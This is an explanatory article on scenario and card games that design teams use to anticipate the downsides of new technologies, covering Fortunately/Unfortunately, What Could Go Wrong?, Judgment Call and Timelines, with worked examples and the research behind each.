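# Scenario games for finding the downsides of new technologies

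## What is a scenario game, and what is it meant to find?

A scenario game is a short group exercise with rules and turns, in which players invent possible futures for a technology to notice what could go wrong before it is in use. Designers, engineers and researchers play these games at company meetings and conference workshops, typically in small groups for about an hour. Some games use cards, including the one presented in Martelaro and Ju's *What Could Go Wrong?* (2020), a workshop on the drawbacks of self-driving cars. The group turns up a prompt card naming a technology, and players answer with response cards, each naming a person, an event or a circumstance. Working teams played this game in Widder, Dabbish and colleagues' *Power and Play* (2024). The prompt could be "autonomous food delivery" and the responses "blind user" or "locusts", and the players then discussed the trouble that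 might follow. Other games need no equipment. In Fortunately/Unfortunately, players add lines to one story, starting alternately with "fortunately" and "unfortunately".

### Why harms come to light late

The people who make a technology can change it most easily while it is new, but that is also when they know least about its effects and nobody has the evidence to justify interfering. By the time that evidence exists, people have built the technology into their lives and it is much harder to change. *Critical Foresight of Human-Computer Interaction* (Diefenbach, Stoll and Ullrich, 2025) traces this problem, called the Collingridge dilemma, to David Collingridge, who wrote about it in the early 1980s.

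Courts and legislatures mostly act after that point. Andrews notes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* (2024) that a person suing for damages in the United States usually has to show harm that has already happened, and that a problem usually needs headlines and organised advocates before lawmakers take it up. Andrews sees some sense in waiting for evidence, because a society then wastes less effort on trivial worries, but finds it morally and intellectually unsatisfying.

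*Approaching Unanticipated Consequences* (Darby, Sawyer and Bencomo, 2023) describes two cases that illustrate what early thinking would have had to catch. Apple released the AirTag, a small tracking device, in 2021 to help people keep track of their belongings, and people soon used it to stalk others and steal cars. iPhones warned their owners of an unknown AirTag nearby. Apple eventually released an app for Android phones, but their owners had to start each scan themselves.

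The other case is Horizon, the till and accounting system that Fujitsu built for the UK Post Office. Its defects produced accounting errors that looked like missing money, and the Post Office prosecuted the people who ran its branches. Hundreds of them suffered financial penalties, some went to prison and some took their own lives. All large software has defects. These people were ruined by the Post Office's conduct, together with contracts that gave both organisations reasons to disbelieve reports of faults. An engineer could have found every accounting error in Horizon without foreseeing the prosecutions. To foresee them, somebody had to imagine what the branch, then the auditor, then the court would do about an error.

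Few people do this routinely. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer science researchers at North American universities about the unintended consequences of their work for *That's important, but*. All 20 called the subject important, and 18 had already seen such consequences from their own projects, but none looked for them proactively. Ten said they spent too little time on the question, and four said they spent none. They considered it when a grant application, an ethics-board form or a conference required a statement. Several trusted the ethics board to catch any important problems, although US rules bar those boards from weighing effects on society at large. The sample is small, but the interviewers chose these researchers because the public might one day use their systems, which should, if anything, have made them more alert than most.

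Lack of time and the pressure to publish were part of the explanation. The other main barrier was that the researchers knew of no formal procedure to follow. In 2009 Sveiby and colleagues, who study innovation, had already regretted the lack of "reliable methods for anticipating undesirable consequences of innovation". Darby and colleagues quoted them in 2023 and added that such tools barely exist in software development. *Speculating the Impacts of Mediated Social Touch Technology* (2026), on devices that carry touch between people, cites evidence that expert researchers struggle to foresee the wider social effects of what they build.

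Psychology also makes downsides harder to find. Diefenbach and colleagues note that looking for faults in one's own idea conflicts with the wish to protect one's self-regard, that people favour information that confirms their beliefs, and that members of an enthusiastic team reinforce one another's hopes. A game gives such a team a rule that requires someone to point out problems.

### Scenarios, forecasts and downsides

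A scenario describes a course of events that could happen, without claiming that it will. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, add that it should trace back to current events, trends and policies, which distinguishes it from pure fantasy. They reviewed 59 computing papers that use scenarios and found six different names for the practice, the most common being "speculative design", so finding this literature requires several search terms. Of the 59 papers, 22 mainly aimed to learn what some group of people needs or values, and only ten mainly aimed to anticipate threats and risks.

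Andrews defines a prediction as a claim about the single most likely future, a forecast as a prediction with a date, and foresight as the study of several plausible futures so that people can prepare for their consequences. Scenario games are a form of foresight.

Players look for downsides, meaning harms, failures or unwanted trade-offs that a technology brings, whether or not its makers foresaw them. The more common term, "unintended consequence", is imprecise. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1936 of "unanticipated" consequences, good or bad. Many later writers say "unintended" instead, but Do and colleagues warn that the two differ, because people often foresee effects they do not intend. Andrews gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller, knowing it causes drowsiness, and tells the patient not to drive. Critics cited by Do and colleagues also say that the word "unintended"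 excuses companies for results that anyone could have predicted. The misuse of Apple's AirTag is a downside whether Apple missed the danger to Android owners or judged it acceptable. Darby and colleagues call the misuse predictable but cannot tell which of these happened.

Andrews reports that futurists divide unintended consequences into those that somebody anticipated and those that nobody did, and use their methods to move consequences from the second group to the first. A scenario game has the same purpose. It can do nothing about a downside that the makers already know of and have accepted, though it may make their decision harder to keep quiet.

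Adding an item to the list of known possibilities is different from judging how likely it is. Suppose a group playing with the food-delivery card imagines a robot that stops across the pavement in front of a blind pedestrian. The players need only one coherent story to add this to the list. To judge its likelihood, they would need to know how many robots will be on the streets, how often they stop, and how well they detect people. They can't get this information from the story, however vivid it is. A list is bad when it omits something that later happens, but even with a complete list, a judgement of likelihood is bad if events turn out much more or less frequent than it implied.

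The first step is to list possible harms. *Dark Speculation* (2025), on the risks of advanced AI, calls listing harms that have not yet happened an underdeveloped kind of work. It compares this with the study of adverse events such as toxicity, which somebody had to describe and then measure before anyone could analyse patterns and causes. Diefenbach and colleagues likewise advise designers to brainstorm openly first and rate plausibility, probability and severity later. A group that stops to argue about odds after each idea will produce fewer ideas, and will probably lose the unusual ones first.

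### Games with a purpose, old sense and new

Writers on scenario games often call them "games with a purpose". The phrase first had a narrower meaning in computing, where it referred to a game that produces useful work as a by-product of play. The model was the ESP Game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built to get people to label the pictures on the web (*Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, 2004). Computers then could not reliably tell what a picture showed, and paying people to type descriptions was slow and expensive.

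The game paired two strangers at random over the internet. Both saw the same picture, and neither could see what the other typed or send a message. Their only instruction was to type the same word as their partner. If one typed "purse", "bag" and "brown" while the other typed "handbag" and then "purse", they matched on "purse", scored points and moved to the next picture. They tried to get through 15 pictures in two and a half minutes. The picture was all they had in common, so the easiest way to match was to type a word for what was in it.

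A match made a label trustworthy because two people who cannot confer are unlikely to type the same wrong word. The designers could have required several pairs to agree on a label before accepting it, but in the version they ran, one pair was enough. Each accepted label became a "taboo word" that later pairs could not use for that picture, which pushed players from words like "man" and "picture" towards more specific terms. Players could in principle have cheated, for example if many of them had agreed beforehand to type "a" every time. Random pairing made this hard, and a sudden drop in the time pairs took to match would have revealed it.

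In the four months from August 2003, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures. To test the labels, von Ahn and Dabbish showed 20 of the pictures, each with its first six labels, to 15 people who had never played. On average, the judges said they would use 5.1 of the six labels to describe the picture to someone who could not see it, and that only 0.1 had no connection to it. All 20 pictures came from the minority with more than five labels, so the result is weaker evidence about pictures on which pairs struggled to agree.

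Design researchers later adopted the phrase "game with a purpose" and used it more loosely. Edwards, Wintersberger and colleagues (2021), in *CUI @ Auto-UI*, apply it to *What Could Go Wrong?* and to *Judgment Call*, a card game about the ethics of products, because both make it easier for players to discuss difficult topics. They chose Fortunately/Unfortunately for their own workshop for the same reason. *The UnScripted Trip* (Yu, Berrio Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes card games in general as "also known as 'games with a purpose'", citing von Ahn and Dabbish. In this later sense, a game with a purpose is any game that people play to start a serious discussion.

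*What Could Go Wrong?* has lost the ESP Game's check on answers. In the ESP Game, a bad answer failed to match the other player's and so never became a label. In *What Could Go Wrong?*, one player, the "Card Czar", picks the winning combination, and the rules do not require the choice to be based on plausibility, so a funny card can beat a worrying one. The players also hear each other, so a second player who takes up the first one's idea does not independently confirm it.

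It would be hard to add this agreement check to a scenario game. ESP players could judge a word against the picture in front of them, but a harm that has not happened can't be observed. If two separate groups invented the same accident, the match would mainly show that the accident is easy to think of. Requiring agreement would also discard every idea that only one player had, and those are the ideas the team holds the session to find. Any checking of the notes therefore has to happen afterwards, in the debrief (the discussion in which the group sorts what it invented) or through research.

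### The games among other methods

Scenario games are one of many methods for bringing out the negative ethical or social consequences of a technology. Diefenbach and colleagues searched the literature for such methods, narrowed about 150 sources to 40 methods, and sorted these into five clusters.

| Cluster | Methods | What people do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology assessment | 9 | Study the effects of a technology on society, politics and the environment, traditionally with quantitative models | Ethical Technology Assessment |
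| Speculative and critical design | 19 | Make stories, objects or staged situations from possible futures to provoke discussion | Tarot Cards of Tech, Security Fictions |
| Scenario planning | 7 | Explore several possible futures so that decision-makers can prepare | Futures Wheel |
| Crowdsourced prediction | 2 | Pool many people's judgements about one outcome | Delphi, prediction markets |
| Combined frameworks | 3 | Join several foresight methods | Threatcasting |

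The game-like methods fall in the second cluster. Tarot Cards of Tech and Security Cards are decks for designers and developers, and Security Fictions is a role-playing game in which software developers look for threats. The reviewers rate all three as needing few resources. They rate 16 of the 40 methods as needing many, including Delphi, which polls experts anonymously over several rounds and shows them a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In formal scenario planning, an organisation uses research to build a few contrasting futures and tests its strategy against them.

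Of the 40 methods in the review, 23 focus on negative outcomes and 17 cover both good and bad ones. The review covers only a sample of the field. It omits *What Could Go Wrong?*, which would belong with the 23, Fortunately/Unfortunately, which would belong with the 17, and *Judgment Call*. It also omits the newer software that *RiskLens* (2026) describes, such as AHA!, which uses language models to write examples of how a system's failures could hurt particular groups, and BLIP, which gathers reports of undesirable consequences from online articles.

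The complaint that reliable methods barely exist can be true even though there are 40 methods. Do and colleagues observe that people have often assumed such approaches work in practice, and that some are difficult to evaluate. Diefenbach and colleagues compared their 40 by cost, audience and focus, but did not measure how many real harms each would have caught. They argue that a light method may be better than none, since nobody will use one that demands too much. That holds as long as players do not conclude from an hour with a deck of cards that a technology is safe.

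In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose using experiments to predict the social effects of future technology, which they say people have traditionally predicted by qualitative, narrative means. Experimenters would simulate the technology, assign participants to controlled variations of the future, and measure how participants think and act. They could choose which futures to simulate from a list of scenarios.

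## How is Fortunately/Unfortunately played, and what does a round produce?

A game of Fortunately/Unfortunately starts with a plain statement, and the players take turns adding one sentence each. The sample story in the Israeli Ministry of Education's *Fortunately, Unfortunately*, a classroom handout for speaking practice, starts with a man on an airliner that has run out of peanuts, but fortunately he is allergic to them. A few sentences later he turns out to be the pilot, and the autopilot is doing a barrel roll around a thundercloud.

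### From a folktale to a workshop

Storytellers alternated good and bad news long before this became a game. Folklorists file such stories as type 2014 in the Aarne–Thompson–Uther index, the standard catalogue of folktale plots. Folklore & Fiction's *ATU 2014 "Chains Involving Contradictions or Extremes"* (2021) reproduces the entry. In one variant, a man who has been away hears the news from home, and the two speakers answer each item with "That's good" and "No, not so good", or "That's bad" and "No, not so bad". In another, someone has killed a wolf, which is good, but not very good, because the squire claimed the skin.

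Remy Charlip's 1964 picture book *Fortunately* follows Ned, a boy invited to a party far away. A friend lends him an airplane, its motor explodes, he finds a parachute, and the parachute has a hole in it. Kirkus Reviews (1964) called the book "more of a word game for group use than a story" and expected children to imitate it endlessly. Bird (2012), in *Top 100 Picture Books #81*, recalled relying on it at story times in the New York Public Library and listed several later picture books as imitations.

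Charlip's book is the most likely source of the game's wording, but the alternating form is older than he is. The book and the game use the same two words, and a reviewer saw a group game in the book as soon as it came out, though Charlip may have written down something children already played. People who use the game now don't settle its origin. Skills Converged's *Fortunately*, a workplace training exercise, dates the game's popularity to the 1980s without naming an inventor, and Edwards and colleagues call it an improvisational game.

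Teachers and trainers have adapted the game for different purposes. In the version from CODE, an association of drama teachers in Ontario, a leader supplies the opening sentence and the group tries to build a coherent story. The University of Montana's *Classroom Improv Games* presents it as practice in staying flexible when plans go wrong. Skills Converged suggests using it to review a troubled project. In its example, a team crowdfunds a computer game, and nearly every solution causes the next problem. Marketing brings in cash, the cash raises expectations, the team hires more people to meet them, and the hiring makes communication worse.

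### The 2021 workshop on talking to cars

Edwards and colleagues planned a workshop that applied the game to conversational interfaces in cars, which drivers or passengers operate by talking. It was to be held online on 9 and 10 September 2021, as part of a conference on vehicle interfaces. They mainly wanted researchers who work on cars and researchers who work on conversation with machines to start projects together. They took the idea of a game from *What Could Go Wrong?* and also expected it to save time on introductions.

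In their call for participants, Edwards and colleagues asked everyone who wanted to attend the workshop to send in a short research biography beforehand, with three optimistic and three pessimistic views of the future of these interfaces. Each view could be a single sentence starting with "fortunately" or "unfortunately". Suggested topics included children talking to the car, the law, accessibility, and doing other tasks while driving. The organisers planned to use the views as openings for the game.

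The first day's session would last 90 minutes. After a ten-minute introduction, including a demonstration round, the organisers would split people into groups of four to seven for 50 minutes of play. Each group would have at least one organiser to write down the lines. A round would end when each player had added one line. The group would then go back through the lines one at a time and expand on the upside or downside in each, while the organisers mapped the discussion on Miro, a shared online whiteboard. Several more rounds would follow. In the last 30 minutes, all the groups would meet and walk through one another's boards.

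These rules limit how many downsides a group can reach in the story itself. A round of four to seven alternating lines has two to four that start with "unfortunately". If each round and its discussion took ten minutes, a group would finish five rounds in 50 minutes and have 10 to 20 unfortunate lines on its board, plus any downsides that came up in discussion. That is a modest number for several experts, so much depends on the discussion.

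On the second day, the organisers would choose scenarios from the first day and give each one to a new small group of people with mixed expertise and an interest in that scenario. They wanted the scenarios to cover different areas, such as law and safety, the future of work, and technical problems. Each group would spend 50 minutes drafting a five-year research agenda that covered the questions raised by every line of the scenario and proposed ways to answer them. The players would pretend to have won a large grant that covered their expenses and let them work with colleagues who were not in the room. The organisers hoped this would encourage people to share their skills and contacts.

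Afterwards the organisers meant to send the boards and a summary of each agenda to all attendees, post the summaries on their community's website, and point people to conferences where they might publish together. No published report of the workshop's results appears to exist. The programme page by Edwards and colleagues still describes both days in the future tense, so the public record is a plan, without attendance figures, stories or agendas. Another workshop at the same conference, on voice agents in vehicles, did publish its findings in *Jarvis in the car* (2022). The 2021 design is a useful model for running the game, but it is not evidence that the game works.

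### A round about a car's voice assistant

The round below is an illustration and does not come from the workshop. Five engineers and researchers are discussing an assistant that reads messages aloud to drivers and takes dictated replies. The facilitator opens with an optimistic view that one of the participants sent in.

| Line | What it adds | A question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Opening: "Fortunately, drivers can now answer messages without taking their eyes off the road." | Upside: eyes and hands stay free | Do people drive as well while dictating as they do in silence? |
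| Player 1: "Unfortunately, the assistant starts reading Maria a long message from her manager as she joins a motorway, and she misses the lorry beside her." | Downside: speech takes attention at the worst moment | When can an assistant safely interrupt a driver? |
| Player 2: "Fortunately, an update makes it hold all messages while the driving is difficult." | Remedy: the car delays speech | Can a car tell from steering, speed and traffic how busy its driver is? |
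| Player 3: "Unfortunately, it holds a message from the school for an hour, while Maria's son is having an asthma attack." | Downside: the delay keeps back news the driver needs | How often would software mistake an urgent message for an ordinary one? |
| Player 4: "Fortunately, the school can mark its next message as urgent, and the assistant reads that out at once." | Remedy: senders can override the delay | Who should have the right to mark a message as urgent? |
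| Player 5: "Unfortunately, Maria's manager discovers the urgent mark and puts it on everything." | Downside: employers defeat the safeguard | Who is liable if Maria crashes while listening to a message her employer marked urgent? |

The five players have named three downsides and two remedies, and in the last line Maria is back in the same danger as in the first. Someone listing the risks of reading messages aloud would probably include distraction, but would be less likely to include "managers will abuse the urgent mark", because the original product has no urgent mark. One player had to invent it as a remedy before another could see how it would fail.

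The team then has to discuss each line to turn the story into something it can use. At player 2's line, the scribe might ask what counts as difficult driving. Somebody points out that sensors can detect a busy junction but would struggle to detect a driver who is tired or upset. At player 4's line, someone asks whether a school secretary would know that the urgent mark exists. If not, the remedy works only for people who have read the instructions, and the scribe records that as a fourth downside.

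Some of these questions are specific enough to test in an experiment. Player 1's line raises the question of when a machine should interrupt, and Edwards, Doyle and colleagues (2024) studied a closely related question in *Comparing Perceptions of Static and Adaptive Proactive Speech Agents*. They compared how people perceived two prototype voice agents that interrupt a task unprompted. One adapted its speech to the urgency of the message and the difficulty of the task, and the other did not. The study did not come from the game, since interruption by voice assistants was already Justin Edwards's doctoral subject in 2021.

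If the organisers picked Maria's story for the second day, the new group might include a psychologist, a speech researcher and a lawyer. Their agenda could start with a driving simulator and sensors that measure strain, then move to recordings of real journeys and interviews with school staff and employers about what they would mark as urgent. The lawyer would work on liability from the start. This format suits researchers looking for collaborators, but a carmaker's engineers would want to know which lines on the board call for a change to the product before release, and a five-year agenda puts that decision off.

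### Who gets which word

Because the words alternate, each player in an even-sized group gets the same word every time the story goes round the circle. In a group of four, for example, the first player takes turns 1, 5, 9 and so on, which are all odd. With an odd number of players, each player's word changes on every circuit. The first of five players takes turns 1, 6 and 11, which switch between odd and even.

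The Israeli Ministry of Education handout mentions this effect and suggests swapping the words halfway through. Skills Converged recommends an odd number of players. In a classroom the worst result is boredom, but in a group looking for downsides, a player who always has "fortunately" only has to supply good news and remedies. If that player is the only one who knows how children behave in cars, the group will probably miss the harms only she would have thought of, unless she raises them in the discussion.

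If each player says one line per round, as in the 2021 plan, and every round starts with the same player and the same word, each player still gets the same word every round, whether the number of players is odd or even. The simplest fix is to alternate the first word between rounds, so that every player gets the other word. Some improvisers instead draw a playing card before each line, red for "fortunately" and black for "unfortunately". That also breaks the pattern, but it allows two bad lines in a row, so a harm can get worse before anyone repairs it.

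### One story out of many

Each line rules out other stories. Once player 1 had chosen the badly timed message, the round was about messages. Nobody brought up a child in the back seat giving the car orders, or a driver with a stammer whom the assistant can't understand, although children and accessibility were both on the workshop's list of topics. If each of the five players had three sensible sentences to choose from, the group could have told 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 different stories, but it told only one. Any downside that appears only in the other stories is missing from the notes, and readers can't tell from a coherent story what it left out.

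The group can recover some of these by drawing a map. They go back to a line, ask what else could have happened there, and draw the answer as a new branch. Adding one alternative at every line takes only five more sentences. The best lines to start with are the earliest, because everything later depends on them. At player 1's turn, for example, someone offers "Unfortunately, the assistant can't follow Maria's stammer", and the group continues from there to problems very different from those in the first story.

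The 2021 plan included a map for considering "the branching consequences of future decisions". But the steps the organisers described have players expand on lines already spoken and don't include inventing different ones, so a facilitator who wants branches has to ask for them. One way to do this comes from *Choose your own adventure*, an exercise for improvisers. One person stays outside the story and maps its decision points while the others act it out. That person then asks where a decision might have gone differently, and the players return to that moment and take the story another way, repeating this several times. The scribe is a good choice for drawing the map because they have no part in the story to defend.

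The views that players send in beforehand also widen the search. Five players with six views each would supply 30 possible openings, 15 of them pessimistic, and five rounds would use only five. The organisers can put the other 25 on the board unchanged, so that the harms players thought of before the game are also recorded.

### The complaint that the game destroys its story

Some improvisers dislike Fortunately/Unfortunately because each line undoes the one before, so nothing accumulates. Ned gets a plane and loses it, then gets a parachute and finds the hole. The Ministry's handout says the stories tend to drag on with no clear ending. Writelike's *Not killing stories*, a guide to a group writing game, lists "cancelling" among the habits by which nervous players kill a shared story. Cancelling means wiping out what has just happened, as when someone lights a fire and rain immediately puts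 it out. Following the improvisation teacher Keith Johnstone, the guide suggests curing the habit by naming it and playing games that require it, which Fortunately/Unfortunately nearly does.

A ruined plot matters little to a team that wants a list of downsides, because the team keeps the separate lines and what people said about them, and nobody will perform the story again. A reversal can even help, as when player 5's line showed how a remedy might fail.

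It does matter if a player erases a harm without dealing with it. Suppose player 2 had said, "Fortunately, Maria was only dreaming." The motorway, the lorry and the distraction would all vanish, and player 3 would have nothing to work with. The facilitator can prevent this by adding a rule that the bad event stays true and the next line must respond to it. Skills Converged already asks that every statement follow directly from the previous one, and has the facilitator step in when somebody takes the story elsewhere. Short rounds also help, since the group has less time to drift off topic.

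A quick, plausible fix is harder to deal with than an obvious joke. In the University of Montana guide, the aim is to keep the story moving "without getting stuck on obstacles", and teachers ask how quickly the class found a fortunate solution. That is sensible training for students who panic over setbacks, but a safety discussion needs to stay on the obstacles because they are what the group came to examine. Player 2 resolved a near-collision with one software update that no one had designed, tested or paid for. Some harms have no remedy, yet the rules still require the next player to say something fortunate.

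The discussion afterwards can correct this. The scribe can read out each "unfortunately" line without the line that followed it and ask whether the harm would still occur if the repair failed or never arrived. In Maria's case, the harm in player 1's line would still occur. The scribe should then record "drivers miss other vehicles while messages play", with the update beside it as an idea that still needs testing.

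The group should also ignore how many fortunate and unfortunate lines a round produces, because the rules keep the two numbers about equal whether the technology is harmless or lethal. Skills Converged praises the exercise for this balance, which prevents anyone from saying too much of either.

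## How do card games and writing games turn a technology into a list of harms?

In Fortunately/Unfortunately, players have to think of everything themselves, so if nobody in the group has considered blind pedestrians, they will probably not tell a story about one. A card game gives players part of the idea before anyone speaks. A writing game gives them a familiar form to fill in, such as a product review or a newspaper headline, and they have to decide who is affected and how.

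### What Could Go Wrong?

Nikolas Martelaro and Wendy Ju were still developing What Could Go Wrong? when they scheduled it for an online workshop on 21 September 2020. They gave it one hour of the two-hour programme, followed by 20 minutes of general discussion. They also invited people to write 1,000 to 2,000 words beforehand on a downside of self-driving cars, and asked whether invitees knew of one that few others discussed.

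The form comes from Apples to Apples and Cards Against Humanity, party games in which players match cards from their hands to a card on the table. In the rounds Widder and colleagues describe, one player is the judge, called the Card Czar, and plays no card. The group draws a random prompt card, and each of the other players plays one response card. The Czar then leads a discussion of the prompt with one chosen response or with all of them. When the group wants to move on, the Czar names the winning combination, and another player becomes the judge.

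Suppose the prompt is "autonomous food delivery" and a player answers with "random crashes". The players will first think of a robot hitting a cyclist. Then one of them may point out that software crashes too, and that a bad update could freeze every robot in the city at lunchtime and block the pavements for people in wheelchairs. Neither card mentions updates or wheelchairs. The pairing helps only by keeping five people on the subject of crashes for ten minutes or so, long enough to get past the obvious answer. Absurd cards can work the same way. Locusts are an unlikely problem for a delivery company, but a swarm would cover a robot's cameras, and so would wet snow.

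The four teams that Widder and colleagues observed played between three and eight rounds in an hour and a half, with no time limit on each round. A group of five puts down four responses per round, so it would see 12 pairs in three rounds and 32 in eight. It may discuss far fewer, because the Czar can choose one response and leave the rest. To get a full list, a scribe would need to copy down the losing cards as well.

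Only the cards are specific to one technology, so Martelaro and Ju adapted the game from self-driving cars to artificial intelligence in general by changing the cards and keeping the rules. The AI deck is free to download, and anyone can add to it. A printed AI Edition followed in August 2025. It is for one to six players and takes 30 to 60 minutes. Martelaro and Ju recommend it to product teams, teachers, and students learning to analyse hazards.

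In the description of the printed edition, a "consequence card" replaces the response card, and players compete to play the most "hilariously dystopian (or surprisingly realistic)" one. This change may leave players with less to do. A card like "Blind user" gives a circumstance, and players have to work out the harm. If a card already states the consequence, they only have to explain how the technology would lead to it.

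Other people have found the format easy to copy. *Practising responsibility* (2025) describes a university course on the ethics of language technology in which three groups of students independently made card games about AI. One used prompt and response cards, and its players tried to make the funniest sentence. In What Could Go Wrong?, the group discusses what the combinations would mean before the judge picks a winner, which distinguishes it from a party game.

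### Judgment Call

Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy (2019), in *Judgment Call the Game*, presented an exercise in which players write product reviews as other people. They developed it at Microsoft for teams building AI products. According to *Responsible innovation*, a Microsoft article introducing a public toolkit that includes the game, it puts the company's six principles into practice: fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, inclusion, and accountability.

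The materials are three small decks, a whiteboard, index cards and pens. The team first chooses a product and lists its stakeholders, the people and organisations it could affect. UXP2's *Judgment Call The Game*, an entry in an online collection of ethics methods for designers, divides them into direct, indirect and excluded stakeholders. In IoF2020's *Review Break*, an adaptation of the game for smart farming, direct stakeholders interact with the technology, and they include hackers and livestock as well as farmers. Indirect stakeholders, such as a user's family, are affected without interacting with it. Excluded stakeholders can't use it, perhaps because they have a disability or their old software won't work with it.

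Each player then draws a rating, a stakeholder and an ethical principle, and writes a review of the product in that stakeholder's voice. In UXP2's summary, players also draw a wild card at the start that gives them another card for their hand. According to *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026), each player in the original game first imagines what features the product might have, then imagines what using them would be like for the stakeholder, and then writes the review.

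IoF2020's rules give the example of a sensor that tracks the location and temperature of wine in transit. A player who has drawn the transport company and "privacy" writes that the firm feared the sensor would expose its movements, until the winery signed a contract limiting how long anyone could keep the data. Another player, who has drawn a small wine trader and "inclusiveness", writes that the trader likes the idea but can't afford to join. The trader also complains that the tracking now reveals more transport problems, with no agreement about who should deal with them. Engineers who looked only for ways the sensor could fail would miss this last harm, because it occurs when the sensor works.

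The rating reflects the stakeholder's interests, not the company's. A five-star review from a hacker means the product is easy to break into, so a group that discarded favourable reviews to save time would lose some of its best warnings.

A small deck can produce many different briefs. The stakeholders in the wine example are a winemaker, a transport company, a trader, an insurer, a hacker, a consumer and a retailer. With these seven, five ratings and Microsoft's six principles, a team could draw 7 × 5 × 6 = 210 briefs from 18 cards. Two more stakeholders would raise the total to 270. Five players who each write three reviews produce 15 reviews, about 7% of the 210, so a second session on the same product would overlap very little with the first.

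The 210 briefs won't yield 210 different harms. A consumer who gives one star for privacy will make much the same complaint as one who gives two, and 84 of the briefs carry one of the two favourable ratings. Drawing the briefs is useful because players don't choose their own, so an engineer who always worries about reliability may have to write as an insurer about fairness.

When everyone has finished writing, one player collects the reviews, shuffles them and deals them out again, and the players take turns reading them aloud. Each review carries the stakeholder's name, so the group hears a criticism without being told which colleague wrote it. Players may still guess, since IoF2020 lets them lay their cards face up on the table while they write. The team then chooses which problems to pursue. Seo and colleagues give the original game's criteria: which ideas would have the most impact, which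 are the most problematic, which involve an existing potential for harm, and which kept coming up. The players finish by proposing solutions. Each of the four stages takes 10 to 15 minutes, and IoF2020 allows 60 to 90 minutes for three to eight players.

In Seo and colleagues' own version, language models run the discussion and also take part in it, to relieve teachers, who can't guide every group in a class at once. The researchers tried it on 45 science and engineering undergraduates in groups of three. Three AI participants joined each group, with outlooks that stressed care for others, duty and practicality. The researchers report a positive influence on the students' ethical sensitivity, which they measured by having students rate statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions". Those ratings measure how capable the students felt, which may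 differ from how many harms they could find.

Microsoft warns that the game doesn't replace research with real users, and its toolkit includes a separate exercise, Harms Modeling, for judging how severe, frequent and likely each harm would be. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the ethics and society group, which made the game, had about 30 people in 2020, shrank to about seven in October 2022 and closed in March 2023, although Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. Judgment Call has outlasted the team, and Yu and colleagues, like Seo and colleagues, built on it. Yu and colleagues also drew on What Could Go Wrong? when they designed The UnScripted Trip.

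### Timelines

A product review covers one person's experience, and some harms are hard to see at that scale. If a thousand employers use the same hiring software, rejected applicants might each write a mildly annoyed review without being able to know that the same people were being turned away everywhere. *Timelines* (Wong and Nguyen, 2021) presents an exercise that covers society as a whole and then individual lives.

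It needs sticky notes, index cards, markers and a large triangle drawn on paper or a whiteboard, with the launch of the technology at the left-hand corner and time running to the right. Groups of four to six people go through six steps:

1. They choose a technology and a place where people would use it.
2. Each person writes stakeholders on index cards, and the group shares them.
3. Each person writes news headlines about the technology, some good and some bad.
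4. They take turns to place the headlines on the triangle, grouping them into several stories.
5. They go back to the stakeholder cards and write a social media post for some of those people, reacting to the world in the headlines.
6. They read out the posts and discuss what surprised them, what is missing, and what is already happening.

Wong and Nguyen show the work of three graduate students who chose a webcam that monitors posture in offices and classrooms. The students thought of more than 30 stakeholders, including chiropractors, school boards and companies that buy data. One group of their headlines was about work, such as "Bonuses tied to posture score" and one about a factory worker fired for sitting badly. In another group, white, wealthy schools banned the cameras, which raised the question of which children would still have them. The students also imagined benefits, such as grocery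 workers using their posture data to argue for chairs.

The posts then described how people experienced these events. A health insurer praised the app for spotting depression in children, while a parent celebrated a school's ban. One student wrote a post as someone who enjoyed earning points for good posture. Another replied as a player who had wanted points so badly that they got a co-worker fired, and now felt guilty. The posts brought out personal harms like this guilt, while the headlines showed wider patterns, such as cameras disappearing only from rich schools.

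The triangle replaced a more rigid design. In an early version, time spread outwards from a point in the middle, and every event led to two more, one good and one bad. The result was close to a map of every story that players of Fortunately/Unfortunately could have told. Early participants found this layout of time somewhat confusing. Such a board also fills up fast, since three rounds of events after a single launch take 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 headlines.

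Wong and Nguyen tried other arrangements before settling on the triangle. Players found a strict order of headlines too constraining, but with no order they had trouble reaching secondary effects, the consequences of consequences. The final rule requires only a rough order, and headlines can contradict one another. When players worry that their headlines don't form one coherent story, the facilitator explains that people experience the same technology differently.

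Another argument against separate good and bad branches is that the same event can belong on both. A school's ban on posture cameras, for example, is good for its pupils and bad for the company selling them. Wong and Nguyen instead told groups aloud to mix good and bad outcomes, and when a group produced only disasters, they asked "positive and negative for who?" Someone usually gains from a harm, often someone with power. Asking for a good headline also led groups to harms they would have missed in a wholly bleak story, such as a well-meant health technology helping some people much more than others. A facilitator who maps a game of Fortunately/Unfortunately could ask the same question and leave the branches uneven.

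They also dropped a chart for sorting stakeholders by type, for similar reasons. Participants concentrated on filling it in well, and talked about ethics more freely without it. People also felt pressure to offer a "good quality" stakeholder when they had no time to think alone, so most steps now start with private writing.

These findings come from a year of trial sessions in 2018 and 2019, held in graduate courses, conference workshops and a university laboratory. Wong and Nguyen discussed what to change after each session. They did not test the boards side by side or count what each produced. They had permission to publish material from only a few participants, and they draw no conclusions from it. Their account is good evidence that a strict branching board can confuse players, but much weaker evidence that the triangle brings out more harms.

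Wong and Nguyen also disagree with IoF2020 about whether a team should discuss its own product. IoF2020 expects more impact if it does. Wong and Nguyen suggest that a fictional or comparable product can keep people from becoming defensive, and would use the team's own only with a group that is comfortable with criticism. Neither tested this. The best choice may depend on timing, since a team about to release a product needs answers about that product, while a team new to such discussions may need practice first.

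### The Black Mirror Writers Room

In a project parallel to Timelines, Wong interviewed 12 user-experience professionals at large technology companies who tried to interest colleagues in ethics. Some had got co-workers to invent an episode of *Black Mirror* about their own company's products. Each episode of the television series tells a separate story, usually about a technology slightly more advanced than today's that does terrible damage. Casey Fiesler, who teaches at the University of Colorado Boulder, had turned the same idea into a classroom exercise, the Black Mirror Writers Room, and made the slides freely available online.

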